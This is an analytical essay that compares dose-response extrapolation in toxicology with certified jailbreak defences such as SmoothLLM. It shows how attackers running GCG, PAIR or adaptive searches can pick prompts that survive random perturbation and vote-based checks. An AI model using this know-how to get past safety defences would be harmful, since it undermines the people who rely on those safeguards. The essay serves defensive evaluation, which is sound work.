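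They also showed that the estimated risk depends on whether the threshold dose is assumed to be log-normal, as the committee proposed, or the measured effect on the body, with anyone above a cut-off counted as ill. The two assumptions are almost always incompatible. In one example, 5% of unexposed people are above the cut-off, and the typical measurement rises in a straight line with dose. At a hundredth of the dose that affects half the population, the extra risk is about 3 in 10 million with log-normal thresholds and about 5 in 1,000 with log-normal measurements. Most of that gap comes from people who were near the cut-off before exposure, which is the additivity argument in another form.

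### Predictions compared with real deaths

All these comparisons are between fitted curves, because nobody knows the true risk at such low doses. In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015) could compare extrapolations with actual deaths because they used insects and extrapolated over a much shorter range.

They tested the independent action hypothesis, which underlies most estimates of the risk from bacteria in food and water. It states that each bacterium has the same small chance, p₀, of causing a fatal infection, however many others are present. That makes it the one-hit model, with each bacterium as a possible hit: if the average dose is k bacteria, the probability of death, P(k), is 1 − e^(−p₀k). A common extension, the beta-Poisson model, lets some hosts be more resistant than others:

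P(k) ≈ 1 − (1 + k/β)^(−α)

where α and β describe how susceptibility varies between hosts. Both curves are nearly straight lines at low doses.

Cornforth and colleagues fed *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects, to caterpillars of the diamondback moth. Each bacterium makes a toxin crystal that helps to perforate the caterpillar's gut, and the holes let in all the bacteria, which gave the researchers good reason to doubt that the bacteria act independently. To check, they gave caterpillars a fixed number of spores from a strain that makes no toxin and added different amounts of toxin separately. Small amounts of toxin did less than their proportional share of the harm, and deaths rose too abruptly with the toxin dose for the independent action model to fit.

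They then imitated a normal risk assessment, using ordinary toxin-producing bacteria and 2,073 caterpillars in two experiments. They fitted both models only to the doses that had killed more than 20% of the insects, chose the beta-Poisson because it had the lower AIC, and extended it to the doses they had left out. At the highest omitted dose, the model overestimated mortality by 87% in one experiment and 161% in the other. The published parameters give predictions of about 15% in the first, where 8% died, and 25% in the second, where between 9% and 10% died.

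The researchers also resampled their data 5,000 times to see whether chance could explain the errors. In the second experiment, the model overestimated mortality at the single low dose in every resample. In the first, it overestimated mortality in at least 89% of resamples at three of the low doses. At the other three, it more often underestimated mortality, but not significantly. The evidence for overestimation is strong just below the fitted range and mixed further down, where few insects died.

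These errors are much smaller than the thousandfold gaps between the gamma and log-normal curves, but the extrapolation was also short, from a mortality of 20% to about 8%. Even over that range, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about two or more. Comparing AICs did not help, because both candidate models assumed independent action.

Overestimating the danger from a pathogen can waste money. Cornforth and colleagues mention a criticism that exaggerated risk estimates led to millions of dollars of unnecessary sterilisation after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They also warn against treating the independent action model's prediction as an upper limit on the risk. If the first few toxin molecules did most of the damage and later ones added little, the true risk at some low doses could be higher than the model predicts.

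### The point of departure

Regulators responded to these problems by separating the part of the curve that the data support from the rest. Mantel and Bryan had already suggested a similar method in 1961, in which an analyst could fit a probit curve, use it to find a lower limit on the dose with a 1% risk, and switch to the arbitrary slope below that limit. But Mantel and Bryan preferred methods that needed no fitted curve, because a large group of animals at one dose can make the curve look precise at other doses even when its shape is wrong.

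The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines made this kind of separation standard practice. The analyst uses the fitted curve only to find the "point of departure", typically the lower limit of the benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk. Below that point, a policy rule applies. If the chemical appears to act in a way that makes the risk proportional to the dose, or if nobody knows how it acts, the analyst draws a straight line down to zero extra risk. If there is good evidence that the response is not linear at low doses, the analyst divides the point of departure by safety factors and does not estimate a risk. By 2018, Crump could find only two chemicals, chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, for which the EPA had accepted such evidence, and the nonlinear approach was not the preferred one for carbon tetrachloride.

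The EPA typically treats an extra cancer risk of 1 in a million as negligible, according to *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (2023). For carcinogens that damage DNA, EFSA instead divides the lower limit of the benchmark dose by people's estimated daily intake, according to *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* (2020). If the result, called the margin of exposure, is more than 10,000, the chemical is a low priority for action. EFSA doesn't convert that margin into a number of cancers.

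These rules can lead to very different limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study puts the point of departure at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, with a 10% extra risk. The limits would then be:

| Rule below the point of departure | Daily limit per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Divide by a traditional safety factor of 100 | 0.01 mg |
| Mantel–Bryan slope down to a risk of 1 in a million | 0.0003 mg |
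| Margin of exposure of 10,000 | 0.0001 mg |
| Straight line down to a risk of 1 in a million | 0.00001 mg |

Crump and colleagues concluded that a straight line from a well-chosen point of departure is probably the least uncertain way to put a numerical upper bound on the risk. Some experts at the Baltimore workshop thought safety factors had the advantage of making it more obvious that nobody knows the risk at low doses. Crump has criticised the EPA's use of such factors because evidence about how a chemical acts determines which rule applies but doesn't affect the size of the factor. The thousandfold difference between the limits in the table reflects a disagreement about policy. The fitted curve affects only the starting dose of 1 milligram, which is within the range tested.

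## How is a fitted curve turned into a safety guarantee?

The straight line that regulators draw below the point of departure is openly a policy choice. Some jailbreak defences come with a stronger-sounding promise called a certificate, a mathematical proof that the defence will succeed with at least a stated probability if certain assumptions hold. Robey and colleagues' certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that every attack has a sharp threshold and uses no fitted curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the threshold with their measured success rates, so any error in the fitted curve affects the guarantee.

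### SmoothLLM's certificate

The certificate assumes that the suffix already works and is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change.

SmoothLLM changes characters all over the prompt, so we first need to know how many changes land in the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S are suffix, and a swap perturbation picks M positions at random. If X is the number of those positions in the suffix, then

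P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick i positions in the suffix and the other M − i in the request, and the bottom counts all the ways to pick M positions. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing i red balls from a bag without putting any back.

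Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) should be. With the printed version, the probabilities for an average Llama 2 prompt add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Their conclusion that fairly weak perturbation gives a strong guarantee can't have come from that version, so the error is probably only a misprint. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct formula.

The next quantity is α, the probability that a single perturbed copy does not jailbreak the model. For a k-unstable suffix, this is the probability that at least k suffix characters change. The average Llama 2 prompt is 168 characters long, including a 96-character suffix, so q = 10% means swapping 16 characters. At least eight of the 16 swapped positions fall in the suffix 80.9% of the time, which would be α for an 8-unstable suffix if every swap changed the character. But a random replacement has a 1 in 100 chance of matching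 the original character, which lowers α to 79.5%.

The last step is the vote, in which the defender wins ties. Because SmoothLLM perturbs each of the N copies independently, the number of copies on which the attack fails follows a binomial distribution, and the defence success probability is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

With ten copies and an α of 79.5%, the DSP is 99.3%.

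Robey and colleagues calculated the DSP for k = 2, 5 and 8 but did not estimate which, if any, fits a real GCG suffix. They describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption.

### Allowing for attacks that survive

The gradual decline that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured contradicts k-instability, so they use a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among perturbed copies with at least k changed suffix characters, at most a fraction ε still jailbreak the model. When ε is zero, this is the original requirement that k or more changes always stop the attack.

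To find α, they split the copies into two groups. In copies with k or more changes, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The definition says nothing about copies with fewer changes, so the cautious choice is to assume that the attack succeeds on all of them. That gives

α_lower = (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

They consider this too cautious, because even one or two changes often stop an attack. Their "tighter" version therefore uses the fitted curve for the copies with fewer than k changes:

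α_tighter = Σ (1 − ASR(i)) × P(X = i) + (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1 and ASR(i) is the fitted success rate with i characters changed. The DSP formula stays the same.

Both versions count a selected character as changed even if its replacement is the same character. In the case study, correcting this would lower α_lower only from 92.9% to 92.7%.

### The case study

Kumarappan and Mehrotra imagine an organisation that wants a DSP of at least 95% for Llama 2 against GCG. It accepts an ε of 5%, for which the fitted swap curve gives a k of 6. SmoothLLM swaps 24 of the prompt's 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the suffix.

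On average, ten of the 24 swaps land in the suffix, and at least six land there 97.8% of the time. Multiplying 97.8% by 0.95 gives an α_lower of 92.9%. The tighter formula gives 94.96%, so a single copy still just misses the target.

The paper says that ten copies are "typically sufficient" and refers to a chart of DSP against N that uses k = 8 instead of 6. The table, which is not in the paper, gives the DSP for both values of k using the more cautious α_lower.

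| Copies (N) | DSP with k = 6 | DSP with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.6% |

Two copies are enough in either column. Under the tie rule, an attack on two copies has to succeed on both. A third copy weakens the guarantee because the attack still needs only two successes but has three chances to get them. An organisation that followed the paper's advice would run five times as many copies as the formula requires.

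The table doesn't justify using only two copies, because it is only as reliable as the calculated α and assumes that α is the same for every attack prompt. Extra copies also provide some protection if the true α is lower than calculated.

### Is k-instability conservative?

For the same k, the original assumption gives a stronger guarantee than Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate. With k = 6, setting ε to zero, as the original assumption does, raises α from 92.9% to 97.8%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption "overly conservative", but a conservative assumption in a safety guarantee understates how well the defence works.

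The original assumption is that the attack always succeeds on copies with fewer than k changes and never succeeds on the rest. The first part overestimates the attack's success, and the second underestimates it. In the case study, only about 2% of copies have fewer than six changes, so the underestimate matters more.

The original formula is also optimistic at high perturbation strengths. As SmoothLLM swaps more characters, almost every copy has at least k changes in the suffix, so the formula's α approaches 100%. But if the floor of the fitted swap curve is real, about 4% of the attacks that initially worked would still succeed on any one copy.

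*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes a certificate as "silent" when its assumption fails. This is logically correct, since the theorem then guarantees nothing. But a defender who enters a value of k still gets a DSP, with no indication in the calculation that the assumption is false.

### Attacks that never worked

Robey and colleagues define k-instability only for attacks that succeed before perturbation. Kumarappan and Mehrotra drop this condition and calculate their fitted success rates over all the attack prompts they tested, including those that never worked.

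A prompt that never works satisfies their definition with k = 0 and ε = 0, so adding failed attacks to the test set improves the certificate. Adding 500 such prompts to the original 500 would halve every success rate on the swap curve and lower the k needed for an ε of 5% from 6 to 4, even though the working attacks would be no easier to stop.

The fitted curve gives a success rate of 30.5% with no characters changed and 4.4% with six changed. If prompts that fail unperturbed also fail when perturbed, about 14% of the attacks that originally worked still succeed after six changes, which is above the organisation's 5% limit. Meeting that limit for these attacks would take about 14 changes, but with 24 swaps only 6% of copies have that many in the suffix. The organisation would have to perturb much more of each prompt to use the certificate with k = 14.

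Using 14% for ε lowers α_lower from 92.9% to 83.7%. Two copies would still meet the 95% target, with a DSP of 97.3%. But with ten copies, the chance that an attack gets through would rise from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 460.

Even this overstates the danger, because most copies have more than six changes in the suffix. The next table shows the fitted swap curve averaged over the number of changes each copy would receive.

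| Success rate on one copy | All attack prompts | Attacks that work unperturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly six suffix characters changed | 4.4% | 14% |
| Average over copies with six or more changed | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Average over all copies | 2.3% | 7.6% |

The last figure corresponds to an α of 92.4% for working attacks, almost the same as the 92.9% in the case study. Kumarappan and Mehrotra used too large a denominator, but they also applied the 5% limit to every copy with six or more changes, although most of those copies fall well below 5% on the curve. The two errors nearly cancel for these values, so the case study's conclusion still holds.

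They don't cancel for patches. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest k = 10 and an ε of 10% for their patch curve. If we apply those values to the case study's prompt, a 24-character patch has 217 possible positions and misses the suffix entirely in 117 of them, or 54%. The results differ enormously between the two formulas:

| Formula | α | DSP with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| α_lower | 38% | 31% |
| α_tighter | 84% | 99.8% |

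Nearly all of the difference comes from patches that miss the suffix. The patch curve starts at a success rate of 20.8%, so the tighter formula assumes that the attack fails on 79% of copies whose suffix is untouched. Most of those failures come from attacks that would have failed without any perturbation. If an attack works unperturbed, a patch that misses the suffix may have no effect, although it could interfere by damaging the request. The 99.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of protection against the attacks that a defender needs to stop.

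The paper's appendix also miscounts the patches that partly overlap the suffix. It includes patches that extend past the end of the suffix, which is impossible because the suffix ends the prompt. With that count, the probabilities in this example add up to 111%. For the full formula, the appendix cites the derivation by Robey and colleagues, which handles the overlaps correctly.

The right denominator depends on what the defender wants to know. Dividing by all attack prompts predicts what share of an attacker's prompts will succeed if the attacker sends them all. But a certificate should also cover an attacker who tests each prompt privately and sends only those that work, which is possible because anyone can download Llama 2.

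The 14% figure also depends on failed prompts still failing when perturbed, and Pratap and colleagues provide some evidence that they may not. They ran SmoothLLM on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, swapping 10% of characters in ten copies of each prompt. Most of their 100 attack prompts came from public collections and used role-play, invented scenarios and similar framing instead of a gibberish suffix. The average success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38%, so at least 14 prompts that had failed without the defence succeeded with it.

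That rise would have occurred by chance about 3% of the time, and it was the largest of 30 comparisons, for which Pratap and colleagues made no correction. They also collected only one undefended response per prompt, so some of the 14 prompts might have worked on a second attempt. The rise is also weak evidence about GCG because these were different attacks. But if perturbation does make some failed GCG prompts work, part of the 4.4% would come from them, and fewer than 14% of the working attacks would have survived six changes.

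Pratap and colleagues explain their results by saying that α falls towards zero because swapping letters does not change what a role-play scenario means. But an α of zero in the certificate's formula means that every attack succeeds, and three of the six models refused every attack with the defence in place. For models that refuse a prompt from the start, k-instability is undefined.

### A bound without a margin of error

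A lower bound on α should be a number that the true α is very unlikely to fall below. The tighter formula instead uses the best-fitting curve, which could easily be too favourable. Even α_lower depends on the curve, because the organisation chose k using that curve.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give only point estimates for the curve in their text, but their chart of the swap fit adds margins of ±0.018 for a, ±0.031 for b and ±0.003 for c. The certificate does not use these margins. If all three values were at the unfavourable end of their ranges, changing six characters would leave a success rate of 5.5% instead of 4.4%, and the organisation would need k = 7. That would lower α_lower to 89.2% and the two-copy DSP to 98.8%, so the case study can tolerate this much error. This check is rough because the three estimates are not independent and the chart does not define the margins.

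Suppose a test at one perturbation strength is meant to show that the true attack success rate is below 5%. If 22 of 500 attack prompts (4.4%) still worked with six characters changed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit would be about 6.2%, which is too high. At most 16 of the 500 could work for the limit to fall below 5%. Fitting a curve to results at many strengths can give a narrower margin of error, but only if the curve has the right shape.

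The patch example leaves an even smaller margin for sampling error. The fitted success rate at ten characters is 9.7%, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra round up to an ε of 10%. With 500 prompts, a rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, more than four times the 0.3 points added by rounding.

A certificate should therefore include two percentages, such as "95% confidence that the DSP is at least 95%". The DSP accounts for chance variation in the perturbations drawn each time the defense runs, while the confidence level accounts for chance variation in the experiment used to fit the curve. Running more perturbed copies of the prompt does not improve the confidence level.

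In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a confidence limit into a defence that hides random tokens instead of changing characters. Their system counts the verdicts on many partly hidden copies of the incoming prompt and calculates a lower limit for the probability of the most common verdict, typically with 99.9% confidence. The system abstains if that limit is not above one half. At 99.9% confidence, the limit can exceed one half only with at least ten copies, even if all the verdicts agree.

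### A certificate based on a straight line

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, avoid k-instability altogether. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If δ is the chance of failure that the defender will accept, the defence meets its target whenever

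α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

With ten copies, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a DSP of 95% only if α is at least 88.7%. Lin and colleagues call this bound "tight", but the exact binomial formula needs an α of only about 70%. With the case study's α of 92.9%, Hoeffding's inequality would require nine copies and the binomial formula two. The inequality is conservative, and its main drawback is the extra computation.

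Finding α is still the harder problem. Lin and colleagues assume that it starts at zero and rises by at least a constant, L, for each unit of perturbation strength q. Starting at zero means the attack always works when unperturbed, which avoids the denominator problem. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term normally means an upper limit on how fast a function can change, which doesn't guarantee that the function changes at all.

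Assuming a steady rise means using a straight line as the dose-response curve, which fits GCG poorly. On the fitted swap curve, changing two characters stops about half of the attacks that initially worked. A straight line through that point predicts that four changes would stop all of them, but the curve gives about three-quarters. Measuring L at a low strength and extending the line would therefore make the defence look stronger than it is. Measuring L at the strength the defender intends to use would avoid this, but the line would then add nothing to the measurement.

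### The limits that Kumarappan and Mehrotra state

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that anyone using their certificate would have to refit the curve on relevant data, because the fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence while it is running.

They also acknowledge that the framework treats the effects of separate character changes as roughly independent, which may be wrong for attacks that rely on particular linguistic structures. This matters most for PAIR, because a model can often process a prompt correctly despite a few typos. They suggest choosing a larger k for such attacks, but no k is large enough if the floor is above the chosen ε. The organisation would then have to accept a larger ε or use another defence.

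## Does a curve averaged over many attack prompts hold for a single prompt or a new attack?

The formula for the defence success probability uses the same α, the chance that a perturbed copy fails to jailbreak the model, for every copy in the vote. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define their ε for one suffix at a time but set its value from a curve averaged over hundreds of suffixes. The prompts behind an average can differ greatly, and voting magnifies the differences.

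Suppose a test finds that 5% of single perturbed copies jailbreak the model, and the defender uses a ten-copy vote in which an attack needs at least six successes. If every attack prompt succeeds on 5% of its copies, an attack wins the vote only 2.8 times in a million. But if 5% of the prompts succeed on every copy and the rest never succeed, attacks win 5% of the time, however many copies the defender adds. Both possibilities fit the test result, yet one failure rate is about 18,000 times the other. The failure rate would be slightly higher still, at 6.1%, if one prompt in 15 succeeded on 75% of its copies and the others never did, which also gives an average of 5%.

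The figure of 2.8 in a million is an extrapolation far into the tail. The test measured a rate of 1 in 20, and applying the voting formula to that rate gives 1 in 360,000. Confirming the lower rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million independent attack prompts, none of which won a vote.

The same problem affects Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study. Their gradual curve rules out a single threshold k shared by every suffix, but each suffix could still have its own. Suppose the thresholds vary in just the way needed to reproduce the fitted swap curve, and the attacks that make up the floor never fail. With the case study's 24 swaps and ten copies, about 2% of all attack prompts would then win the vote, compared with the 1 in 48,000 implied by the certificate. Among attacks that work unperturbed, about 6% would win, which misses the organisation's 95% target. Adding copies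 would not help. (These figures are not in the paper.)

That scenario is probably too pessimistic for GCG. Robey and colleagues measured success rates below 1% with swaps and ten copies, so at most about 1.6% of the prompts can have succeeded on 60% or more of their copies. But a result of "below 1%" could mean a failure rate of 1 in 200 or 1 in 48,000.

### The litter effect

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they give a chemical to pregnant animals and examine the pups. Pups from one litter share a mother and many genes, so they tend to respond alike. Because of this litter effect, ten pups from one litter provide less information than ten pups from ten litters. In a perturbation experiment, each attack prompt corresponds to a litter, and its perturbed copies correspond to the pups.

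The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each litter its own probability of responding. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are usually called α and β, but here they are u and v, because α already has another meaning. The average probability π and the correlation ρ between two members of the same litter are

π = u / (u + v) and ρ = 1 / (u + v + 1)

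If a litter has n members, the variance of the number that respond is

nπ(1 − π) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the ordinary binomial variance, and the part inside them is the overdispersion. Dividing the total number of subjects by the same factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent subjects that would estimate π equally well. For m litters of n, it is

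mn / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies these formulas to an invented experiment with 500 attack prompts, 20 copies of each and an average success rate of 5%. The last column shows how often an attack would succeed in a vote over ten copies.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Attack wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all prompts alike) | 10,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 0.01 | 8,400 | 1 in 52,000 |
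| 0.05 | 5,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 1 in 52 |
| 1 (each always or never succeeds) | 500 | 1 in 20 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 makes the attack seven times as likely to win the vote. It reduces the effective sample size by only 16%, which would hardly matter to a toxicologist estimating the average response. A defender therefore has to measure ρ much more precisely than most toxicologists do.

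For the same average success rate, an attacker who needs only one success gains less from repeated tries when prompts vary in how often they work. If every prompt has a 5% chance of success per perturbed copy, ten copies give about a 40% chance of at least one success. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, ten copies of a randomly chosen prompt still give only a 5% chance. A model can therefore look safe when judged by the success rate per copy but unsafe when judged by the chance of at least one success in several tries.

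### Perturbing each prompt many times

When an experimenter tests each prompt only once at a given strength, n is 1, so the factor in the square brackets is 1 whatever the value of ρ. The number of successes has binomial variance as long as the prompts are independent. The usual confidence interval for the average is correct, but, as in an insecticide trial, the experimenter cannot tell from the data how much the prompts differ.

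Two copies per prompt are enough to tell the extreme cases apart. The probability that both succeed is

π² + ρπ(1 − π)

With 500 prompts and an average success rate of 5%, we would expect both copies to succeed for about one prompt if all the prompts are alike, and for 25 if each prompt always or never works. SmoothLLM's two-copy vote measures the probability that both copies succeed. If Robey and colleagues had also published single-copy rates for the same prompts, readers could calculate ρ.

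Changing the number of copies in the vote can also help show whether success rates differ between prompts. PAIR's 47% success rate in the ten-copy vote on Vicuna could mean that every prompt succeeded on about 54% of its copies, or that 47% of the prompts always succeeded and the rest always failed. With 100 copies, PAIR's success rate would rise to about 74% in the first case and stay at 47% in the second.

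Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a fuller study in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attacks on two models, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, and fitted beta-binomial models to the results. In the attack closest to a perturbation experiment, they randomly changed letters and capitalisation in the requests. Each group of perturbed attempts started from a plainly worded request instead of an optimised attack prompt, so the numbers may not apply to GCG or PAIR.

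The next table uses the paper's fitted values for that attack, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, show how often the attack would succeed under a ten-copy vote if a defender applied SmoothLLM's rule to those attempts.

| Model | Average success per attempt | ρ | Wins if all requests are alike | Wins with the fitted variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
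| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 0.06 | 0.0004% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.7% | 0.28 | 0.13% | 7.0% |

Using the average alone would understate the attack's success about 230-fold on Llama and 56-fold on GPT-4.1-mini.

The beta distribution is an assumption. It passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They attribute the three failures partly to an unusually large number of requests with success rates near 0 or 1. Extra requests near 1 would be particularly bad for a voting defence, because the attack would win almost every vote on them. Feng and colleagues add a separate group of "unbreakable" requests that never succeed, and say the model can be extended in a similar way to requests that always succeed.

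Each prompt's measured success rate is also only an estimate. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of nearly 3%. The beta-binomial model allows for this uncertainty by fitting the success counts directly. In one simulated case, Feng and colleagues calculated that 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of u when divided among about 1,000 requests, with ten attempts each.

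Repeated attempts cannot reveal resistant prompts that are missing from the sample. Suppose one attack prompt in 1,000 survives every perturbation. A sample of 500 prompts would include none of these 61% of the time, even if the experimenter perturbed each sampled prompt a million times. But these prompts alone would let attacks win 1 vote in 1,000, about 360 times the rate calculated for identical prompts with a 5% success rate.

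### How much do prompts differ?

The amount of variation in jailbreak success depends on the model. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, with 100 randomly perturbed versions of each request and 300 responses to each version. This design separates variation between requests, between perturbations of one request, and between responses to the same perturbed text. SmoothLLM takes only one response per perturbed copy, so its vote depends on each prompt's success rate averaged over perturbations and responses.

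In Biroli's model, the logarithms of those overall rates are roughly normally distributed across requests. The fitted values imply these ranges:

| Model | Typical success rate | Range for the middle two-thirds of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.6% | 2.7% to 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | 0.2% to 7% |

The larger model is safer on a typical request, but on the requests where each model is most vulnerable, it is nearly as easy to attack as the smaller one. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's embeddings instead of changing characters, so the ranges are not estimates for SmoothLLM. A human audit of the smaller model's responses also found that only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. If many of the recorded successes are false positives, the ranges partly reflect how the judge's errors vary between requests.

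The attack can also change the shape of this distribution. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) let p be a prompt's probability of getting a safe response. If an attacker draws k responses, the chance that all of them are safe is p^k averaged over the prompts. This is generally higher than the average p raised to the power k, and when k is large, it depends almost entirely on the safest prompts. On Llama 3.2 3B, they found that adding GCG suffixes changed the distribution among these prompts, so that even the safest had some chance of an unsafe response.

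A voting defence such as SmoothLLM depends on the opposite end of the distribution, where attacks succeed on more than half of their perturbed copies. A model could therefore predict Best-of-N attacks well, because it describes the safest prompts accurately, and still be wrong about SmoothLLM. To test the model for a voting defence, an experimenter would need to compare the predicted and observed numbers of prompts with high success rates.

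### From one attack to another

Feng and colleagues say their fitted values describe a particular set of requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these do. The same is true of a dose-response curve. Lin and colleagues show how much the attack matters by testing SmoothLLM against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. They made the attack prompts on undefended models and tried them on the defended ones. The table gives success rates before and after adding the defence.

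| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 80% → 52% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 31% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 60% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 56% → 34% | 64% → 56% |

On Llama 2, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success by 98% but AutoDAN-Turbo's by only 23%. The effect also depends on the model, as SmoothLLM cut GCG's success by only 38% on Qwen2.5. A defender could not have predicted either result from a curve fitted to GCG on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues were comparing SmoothLLM with their own defence, so they had less reason to find its best settings, but that would not easily explain such large differences between attacks on the same model.

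For predicting how a new attack will behave, the sample size is the number of attack methods, just as some toxicology studies count litters rather than individual pups. An experiment with thousands of GCG and PAIR prompts still has a sample of only two, which provides very little information about how attack methods vary. More prompts from the same methods would narrow the confidence interval around the curve without making the curve more reliable for a third method. The available methods also aren't a random sample of future ones, because attackers have a reason to develop whatever current defences fail to stop.

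Defences that don't perturb prompts also do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a test in which Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts, blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests but did substantially worse when the same requests were disguised with three jailbreak methods it had not seen in training.

### Attackers who select the survivors

Attackers can test prompts against their own copy of the defence and keep those that still work, so a level of perturbation that once blocked nearly all attacks can become ineffective. This can happen much faster than insecticide resistance, which develops when repeated spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed.

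Selecting prompts by testing them helps an attacker only if the prompts differ in success rate. If every prompt has a 5% chance per copy, the ones that happen to do well in a test are no better than the rest. But if the average is 5% and ρ is 0.1, as in the fourth row of the litter table, a prompt that succeeds on six of ten copies has an expected success rate of 34% on new copies. Its chance of winning another ten-copy vote is 13%, about 50 times the 0.25% chance for an untested prompt. The original curve would still accurately describe the untested prompts, but the attacker would no longer be using a typical one.

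Robey and colleagues tested an attack designed against SmoothLLM. GCG needs to calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, which SmoothLLM's random edits and vote prevent. They therefore optimised suffixes against a substitute that averages over randomly changed tokens, then tried them on the real defence with ten copies of each prompt. The new suffixes were "no stronger" than suffixes optimised for an undefended model. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM is hard to attack with GCG, but the experiment covers only one indirect method. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept the prompts that survived the real defence.

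PAIR is easier to adapt because it needs only the model's responses. When Lin and colleagues ran it directly against SmoothLLM, its success rate rose on all four models:

| Model | PAIR prompts made without the defence | PAIR run against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 40% |

The increases are modest, and chance could explain any one of them. The rates are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 prompts per model, so even the largest increase would amount to four more successes. Their consistent direction is slightly stronger evidence of a real effect. PAIR also had less room to improve than GCG, because many of its prompts already survived perturbation.

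Much stronger adaptive attacks exist. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 other defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They chose among gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, using whichever they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

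SmoothLLM was not among the 12, so those rates are not estimates for it. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. But they consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The adaptive test of SmoothLLM used a gradient-based attack, so its result is less reassuring. A more demanding experiment would use a text-based attack to search for prompts that succeed against the defended model, then apply new random perturbations to those prompts and fit a separate curve to them. The new perturbations matter because some prompts will have succeeded in the search by luck.

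## How far can curves that fit equally well disagree beyond the data?

Even if attackers never change their prompts, a defender may want a success rate lower than any the experiment measured. The only way to choose a strength for that is to extend the fitted curve, and the answer then depends on the formula. In the invented experiment from earlier, 50% of attack prompts still worked with four characters changed and 10% with eight. Every curve in this table passes exactly through those two results:

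| Curve | 12 characters | 16 characters | 20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0.000015% |
| Weibull | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.0013% |
| Logit | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |
| Exponential after a shoulder | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Logit with a 1% floor | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In the exponential used here, the success rate stays at 100% for about the first two character changes, then falls fivefold for every four more. The last curve has the logit's shape but levels off at 1%.

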